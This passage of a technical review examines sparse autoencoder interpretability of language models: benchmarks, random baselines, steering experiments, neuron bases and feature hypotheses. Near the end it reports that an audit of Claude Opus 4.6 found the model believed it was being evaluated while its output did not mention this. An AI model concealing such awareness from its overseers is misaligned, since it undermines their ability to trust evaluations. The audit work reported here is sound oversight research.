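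Suppose one language model adds up fixed directions and another combines points on curved manifolds. If SAEs trained on both return mixed and unstable latents, researchers can't use those latents to tell the models apart. Even recovering all the synthetic features would show only that an SAE finds a dictionary when one exists. Researchers would also need to know what it returns when none exists, as with the arbitrarily placed atoms on a circle.

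SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models, including the strong latents and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This makes it a more convincing test of SAE designs, but data with curved features might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building synthetic models on rival hypotheses and checking which one best reproduces how SAEs train on language models. That would test the hypothesis itself, though the designers would still have to guess the number of features and how they are related.

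The wrong sparsity can also make recovery fail, as Peng and colleagues argue. This doesn't explain Korznikov's own synthetic results, where the sparsity target was correct, but it may partly explain the results of the team's four designs on SynthSAEBench. The figures below are the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest atom.

| SAE | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
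| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Every design improved with more active latents, although 100 is much further from the true average of 34 than 20 is. Sparsity clearly matters, but matching the true number doesn't reliably give the best results. Matryoshka also came last here, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first on the same benchmark. The two teams trained their SAEs differently and measured recovery differently, so a poor result may reflect the setup as much as the design.

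### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could train only in part:

- **Frozen decoder.** The atoms are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The atoms start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees.
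- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's rows are random and stay fixed, while the activation thresholds and the atoms are learned.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active on average. Probing measures how accurately a concept, such as the language of a text, can be detected from a single latent. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

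| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team also had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each SAE and then use each description to predict which texts would activate the latent. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, while guessing would again score 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, though some still had readable labels such as "words expressing kindness".

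In these results, no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. Korznikov and colleagues' summary that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each score, using the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and significantly better probing and editing scores in about two-thirds of them.

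The baselines also aren't purely random. The frozen decoder in the table draws its atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so these atoms tend to point in the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Training can move a soft-frozen atom until it combines 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of any useful perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large learned component.

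Korznikov's team calculates that a random atom has almost no chance of starting within 37 degrees of a given concept, and infers that soft-frozen SAEs do well without learning meaningful directions. But an atom can contribute to a concept without pointing at it, as Gemma's atom for "short" did for "starts with S". The team's result under a stricter limit is more persuasive. When atoms had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting directions, the learned component could be at most 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68.

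Comparing results across random seeds would probably distinguish these baselines from ordinary SAEs. If two soft-frozen SAEs with different starting directions both moved an atom as far as possible towards the same concept, the two atoms would have a similarity of only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Many atoms of ordinary SAEs pass that threshold, so their recurrence across seeds is evidence of something that the scores in the table don't measure.

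The experiment shows that a high score on these tests doesn't require well-learned atoms. Korznikov and colleagues present this result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design.

### Readable labels from untrained transformers

Even a frozen SAE receives activations from a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on activations from copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens were ones that activated the latent.

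For the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest model, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap's team gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. The scores then dropped almost to chance, so the labelling model was not just finding patterns in noise.

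The readable latents in this control may come from the tokens themselves. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds to one particular word, and such a latent is easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, it spread over more tokens in later layers, as we would expect if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

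A short calculation shows how a random layer can preserve a sparse dictionary. If the input is x = Dz, with a sparse code z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The output has the same sparse code, with the columns of WD as its atoms. An SAE could recover this dictionary, and its atoms would be real in the sense that they generated the activations. But they would describe the input text, not anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with nonlinear steps made even unstructured inputs easier to encode sparsely, and they left open which effect matters more in transformers.

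The spread of activity over tokens did separate trained models from random ones, as did agreement between seeds in GPT-2. The result therefore does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap's team explicitly rejects that reading. Averaging label scores is the problem, because a latent for the word "span" then counts as much as one for an abstract idea. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise a related problem in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A latent's score also depends on how well the labelling model writes its explanation, so a low score may result from a poor explanation or from the latent itself.

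### Testing the tests

If trained SAEs and random baselines get similar scores, the problem may be the benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, using SAEs he had deliberately damaged. He started from a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent received another latent's atom. In the other, he made all the weights random and used a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

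| SAE | Probing with five latents | Labels | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction but leaves the probing and label scores unchanged, because those scores depend only on the codes. A good label is therefore evidence about when a latent is active, but not about whether its atom is the right direction.

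The probing figures in the two studies are almost the same, although the fully random SAE's clearly lower scores on all six tests seem to contradict Korznikov's results. With five latents, Korznikov's frozen encoder scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.85. In both studies, random latents covered about two-thirds of the distance between guessing and the trained score. Korznikov's team calls that competitive, while Chanin treats the remaining gap as a clear difference. Random weights can produce a probing score of 0.74, so a score at that level is less impressive than it sounds.

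Chanin also tested the benchmarks on a perfect SAE, which is possible only with synthetic data. Its atoms were the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench, and its codes gave the exact strength of each feature. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one test, spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a biased classifier, for example one that learns to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is a man, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the latents most associated with gender. With 500 latents switched off, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse.

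Probing scores were more trustworthy because they generally rose as the match to the true features improved. But an SAE can get a nearly perfect probing score even when its atoms are quite inaccurate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity of their atoms to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small differences between SAEs are harder still to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. This supports the reply that equal scores don't prove equal quality, but scores too coarse to detect a bad dictionary still can't serve as evidence that a dictionary has found real features.

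### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that SAE tests have multiplied without an agreed goal. They propose that a dictionary should supply "atomic interpretable units", which people can use to explain a model's behaviour without breaking them down further. They derive five criteria from this goal: each latent represents one concept, no two latents represent the same concept, the latents cover all the concepts, every latent is used, and only a few latents are active on each input.

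Average label scores weight all latents equally, but a few latents often account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by dominance, their average share of the total activation, and score each quarter of the ranking separately. They also use a stricter labelling test, in which a language model sees three texts that activate a latent weakly, moderately and strongly. It must use the label to put them in order, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

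A check of the ranking test used 80 synthetic latents, each with a correct description and a false one that reversed strong and moderate activation. The ranking test preferred the correct description for all 80. Tests based only on whether a latent is active did so for at most 22.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small and did not appear for gated or JumpReLU SAEs. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates (other atoms with a similarity above 0.7), with 1.64 times the average number in the median SAE. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" had atoms with a similarity of 0.74 but were rarely active together. Zhang and Wang call this sharding, because the SAE has split what may be one direction between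 latents for different contexts.

Separating latents by dominance makes label scores more informative, because thousands of clear latents can no longer mask a few important but confusing ones. But the ranking test still uses only the latents' activity, so shuffling the decoder would not change its result.

Whether a dictionary meets the criteria also depends on which concepts the SAE is supposed to represent, and at what level of detail. For three colours and three shapes, the six-atom dictionary can satisfy all five criteria if the concepts are single colours and shapes, and the nine-atom dictionary can if they are colour-shape combinations. Zhang and Wang's standard can therefore show that a dictionary suits a chosen set of concepts, but not that the network uses those concepts. They describe the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal explanations, which also depend on what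 later layers do with each latent.

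## Whether the model uses the elements of a dictionary

A dictionary can describe activations well without being part of how the network works. Whether an atom belongs to the model or only to the description depends on which of three claims the evidence supports:

- The atom is recoverable. Researchers who start from the same activations find it again with new seeds, sizes and data.
- The atom gives control. Changing its strength changes the model's behaviour as its label predicts.
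- The model reads the atom as one variable. Later layers compute with its strength as a whole, so copying that strength from one input to another changes whatever depends on the variable and nothing else.

These three grades of realism about features need separate tests. An atom can recur in every run without affecting the output, and Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can edit facts well with nearly random atoms.

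### When the axes are a convention

Suppose a model represents locations on a map as points in a plane of its activation space. If removing the plane makes the model unable to locate places, the plane is part of how the model works, but any particular pair of axes in it may not be. The same point has coordinates (3, 4) on axes running east and north, and (5, 0) on axes rotated so that the first passes through the point.

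Only the later layers can make one pair of axes special. If they use only the distance from the origin, they get 5 with either pair, and the choice of axes is a convention. But if a later neuron is active only when the eastward coordinate exceeds 2, the eastward direction has a special role in the model's computation. The direction of the other axis is still a convention unless a later layer uses it too.

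The same reasoning applies to the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output and on which researchers often train SAEs. Later layers first multiply this vector by a weight matrix W, and for any rotation R,

Wx = (WR⁻¹)(Rx).

We could therefore rotate every activation in the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's outputs unchanged. The stream's coordinates have no special status, but the rows of W pick out directions in it. Inside a feed-forward block, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating those inputs would change the result. The network supplies these neurons as axes, whereas an SAE has to infer its atoms.

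### Steering along a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether whole manifolds can be used to control Llama-3.1-8B. They moved activations step by step between temperatures, and also from Wednesday to Thursday and between colours that the model had to name from hexadecimal codes. The model's answers changed smoothly and predictably, and they conclude that the manifolds influence its behaviour.

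The smoothness alone is weak evidence, because output probabilities are continuous functions of the activations, so small enough steps always change them gradually. The probability also moved to the appropriate words, which is more informative. But a gradual change from Wednesday to Thursday does not show that the model uses the points in between. It is equally compatible with seven separate states, which is how Gupta and colleagues interpret the weekdays.

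Steering with a single latent is often less reliable, and Bhalla's team suggests that it pushes activations off the manifold. For example, suppose we try to move the point (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 to (0, 1) by adding the atom (0, 1). At strength 1, the result is (1, 1), which is halfway to the target in angle and 1.41 from the centre. At strength 5, the result is (1, 5), which is in nearly the right direction but 5.1 from the centre. Reaching the target also requires subtracting the original value, (1, 0).

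This explanation is plausible for concepts that take different values, such as weekdays and dates, though Bhalla and colleagues offer it as an interpretation of earlier failures, not a measured result. It applies less obviously to concepts that are either present or absent, and steering can fail for those too.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the results of Templeton and colleagues on a public model. They used existing SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 latents. Their standard was that a latent should be active on instances of a concept, and that changing the latent should change the concept's role in the output.

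Steering with some latents changed the model's output in line with the concepts they appeared to represent. A coffee latent in layer 18 was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. A steering coefficient of 2 changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from cocktails to coffee, and a coefficient of −2 stopped the model from mentioning coffee where it otherwise would have. Steering with a latent for regret and sadness made the model continue cheerful prompts with melancholy stories.

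Another latent, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". They count this against SAEs, which are supposed to find human concepts rather than strings of letters. But the latent's effect is consistent with its activity, and both fit the label "words containing *coff*", so only the original label is wrong.

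Correcting a label would not fix every failure. With a coefficient of 1, a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only when the coefficient was 2. In layer 18, five latents had labels related to coffee. The team chose ten terms to suit each label, but the intended latent had the highest score for only two of the five groups of terms. A latent labelled as referring to climate change was active on about 97% of tokens.

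Ronge's team selected these cases by hand, so the cases show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. Well-known successes such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent have the same limitation. The team argues that even a few easily found failures matter if SAEs are to be relied on for safety, and recommends that researchers prioritize reliably predicting and controlling outputs over interpreting internal representations.

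### What a latent reads and writes

Researchers usually label latents by looking at the text that activates them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the model's weights instead, and need no text to form their predictions. They make four comparisons for each latent:

- The encoder row with the model's token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to incoming tokens. This predicts which tokens activate the latent.
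- The atom with the unembedding, which produces the token scores. This predicts which next tokens the latent promotes.
- The atom with the query weights of the next attention layer. This predicts how the latent changes what a position looks for elsewhere in the text.
- The atom with that layer's key weights. This predicts how strongly the latent attracts attention to its position.

A latent counts as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. One such latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged over layers, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B meet these criteria for the tokens they promote. These percentages depend on the choice of cut-offs, which are the median scores in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The trend across layers is more robust,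 with semantic latents common in Gemma's early and late layers and rarer in the middle.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate weights for its embedding and unembedding, early latents mostly match incoming tokens, while late ones mostly match predicted tokens. A label based on predicted tokens would therefore not describe what many early latents do.

Liu and Deng then tested their predictions by removing latents. For 100 semantic latents per tested layer, they used the prompt that activated each latent most and measured the change in the score of the token it promoted most. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic latents with atoms of the same length. The attention predictions also held. The weights indicated that some latents would focus an attention head on a few targets. Removing one of these changed that head's attention by a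 median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched latent. For latents predicted to attract attention, the median ratio was between 9 and 37.

The token result follows partly from how the latents were chosen. An atom aligned with the unembedding direction for "ice" will raise the score of "ice" unless later layers cancel it, and the experiment confirms that they usually don't. The attention result is better evidence of use because it identifies a part of the model that reads the atom. But a head responds to any direction that has a component along its query or key weights, so two dictionaries that cover the same plane with differently rotated atoms could both pass this test. The test shows that a direction matters to the head, but not that the head reads it as one variable.

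### Whether a latent has one effect

A latent could affect the model's output in every context but have a different effect each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. They reconstructed an activation with and without one latent, ran the rest of the model on both versions, and subtracted one set of next-token scores from the other.

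The two reconstructions differ by zⱼaⱼ, the latent's strength times its atom. This difference always points in the same direction, so any variation in the direction of the final effect comes from later layers. Hoang's team repeated the removal in up to 64 contexts per latent and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of effects. An average close to 1 means the latent shifts the output in a consistent direction. For latents without such a direction, they looked for other patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions.

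They studied two groups of latents. "Value-like" latents carry stored information, here the country a city is in. They identified these latents with a swap test, in which copying latents from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there. This comes close to testing whether the model reads something as one variable. However, the procedure selected 2,828 latents in the TopK SAE and 12,900 in the ReLU SAE, far more than the about 200 needed to give each country its own latent. The swap therefore treats "country" as a variable, but a large group of latents carries it. Some of these latents may be unnecessary, since over half of those selected in the TopK SAE had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts.

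"Pointer-like" latents are consistently active when the model has to copy or look up something in its prompt. In one task, the model has to apply rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". In another, it has to match groups of words to arbitrary labels. Removing nine pointer-like TopK latents together reduced accuracy on the matching task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average. The nine matter as a group, though each may not be necessary on its own.

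The table shows how often the effects of a single latent had a simple shape. It leaves out latents with too little data and counts a pointer-like latent once for each task for which it was selected.

| Latents | Number | One consistent direction | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36% |
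| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30% |

Value-like latents more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, but they were no more likely to have one consistent direction. Most latents in the other cases had scattered effects or fitted none of the patterns the team tested.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model by adding a fixed vector, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model uses the latents as units. Hoang and colleagues point out that a latent that helps the model copy a word should affect the score for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Later layers could read "copy the word that followed last time" as a single variable even though its effect on the output changes from prompt to prompt. Testing this would require looking inside the later layers, for example to see whether the same attention heads respond to the latent in the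 same way each time.

An average effect can still be useful when individual effects vary. The Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic, reads concepts from an activation by averaging how later parts of the model respond to small changes in that activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions are noisy enough to corrupt this average. Their improved lens calculates a separate average for each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so a direction's effect seems to depend on context but not to be arbitrary.

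### The strong feature hypothesis

In the essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates two assumptions behind the search for features. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, and the second is that every feature has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together they imply that a long enough list of features would describe everything the model does.

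Smith's first doubt concerns variables with no outside meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which is a real variable but may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a counter, researchers could study the texts that activate it and never work out what it is for, because they would need to understand the procedure that uses it. A latent can therefore be a unit of the model and still fail every test of readable labels.

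The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something without any part of it representing that knowledge. A chess program might always move its knights legally because of many interacting heuristics, even though no part of it represents the rule for how knights move. A system also can't represent every rule it follows, because interpreting and applying each representation would require further rules. If much of a model's knowledge is tacit in this sense, no dictionary, however large, will list it.

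Finding a feature can also leave unanswered the main question of how the network computes it. A latent for Arabic text shows that the network has recognised Arabic, but not whether it did so by detecting the alphabet or responding to grammar, which are very different computations.

One reply to the essay questions whether the strong hypothesis is testable, because researchers using existing techniques may be unable to distinguish a network that has no complete set of features from one whose features are real but incomprehensible. Smith answers that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but did not break down into independent directions, and cites the circular representations of weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues found. That example has become less decisive, since ordered circles can also emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features.

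In the same discussion, Smith observes that strong versions of the hypothesis predict a set of "ground truth" features on which good enough SAEs should converge, and reports no evidence of this even in toy models. Peng and colleagues later found some evidence in the form of persistent atoms, especially in their simulations. Smith nevertheless wishes, in a later review of the essay, that the title had said the hypothesis *is* wrong, because of the regress about interpretation. Smith considers a version that does not require human-readable meanings more defensible, though still doubtful.

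### Atoms, shapes or neurons

Peng and colleagues defend a version of this kind as a testable scientific theory. They explain why different dictionaries should agree by comparing a dictionary of features to a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". They would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the pavement when describing a tree on its own. Once trees and pavements also appear separately, having a word for each is more efficient.

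This argument explains why efficient descriptions might converge, but it is not about the model's computation. The postulate requires only that some function can recover the features' strengths from the activations, and later layers need not compute that function. The atomic theory can therefore be right about what is recoverable without settling what the model uses.

Bhalla and colleagues propose geometric objects as the basic units instead. Researchers would then look for whole manifolds and intervene on them, treating atoms as pieces of a larger structure. This suits concepts such as temperature, where a whole curve has an understandable effect and a single atom covers only part of it. But the problem of convention remains, because a region may divide into parts in several ways, like the hexagon made of segments or triangles. Again, only the computation in later layers could favor one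 division over the others.

The network's own nonlinearity fixes the axes of its neurons, but not those of a dictionary. A neuron in a feed-forward block calculates one number from the activation and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that number. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but several groups argued in November 2026 that this view of neurons was misleading.

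In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both, although its inputs alone make it seem to mix unrelated topics. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

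Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and rejects superposition as the explanation for the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. With later improvements in architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

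If these findings hold widely, they weaken one of the original reasons for training SAEs. But they don't show that each neuron represents one concept, and a network with well-defined neurons can still represent a concept through a combination of them. "John" is one token with two unrelated meanings here, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Neurons are also individual steps that write to the residual stream, whereas an SAE describes everything the stream contains after many such steps.

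### Dictionaries as tools

Leask and colleagues recommend using whatever dictionary size suits the task instead of choosing a single inventory. On this view, a small dictionary with a latent for "scientist" and a large one with a latent for "Einstein" can both be useful, and neither has to be canonical. The practical question is then which tasks SAEs are good for.

A common argument is that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Researchers who already know which concept they want to detect can label examples and train a probe. In a comparison by Mueller and colleagues, probes usually detected concepts better than SAEs did. Simpler methods also often outperform SAE latents at steering, according to work reviewed by Hoang and colleagues. But researchers can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE can suggest one, as when Bhalla's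 team came across a scale of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Discovery also requires less of the dictionary. A latent can lead researchers to an interesting set of texts even if training with another seed would have divided those texts differently, and researchers can then use other methods to check any idea the texts suggest. In a review of the strong feature hypothesis, Smith similarly considers SAEs valuable for exploration and debugging but not as a search for the model's true variables. Smith leaves open whether they are worth the resources needed to develop them.

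Two leading interpretability teams have also become more pragmatic about their goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and judge its progress by empirical results.

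Anthropic's team, which had done much to popularise SAEs, described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because the need is urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to notice misbehaviour. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it took a harmful action.

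This change is evidence about what is practical, but only weak evidence against a true feature basis. Researchers might be unable to reach a complete explanation because no complete dictionary exists, or because one exists but is too large to find and use in time. Lindsey still supports basic research, including descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

A more tractable alternative has been to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The method needs no fixed list of atoms,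 because a sentence can combine concepts freely. As with SAEs, however, training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than explanations that are faithful to the model, so the team checked its audit findings with independent methods.
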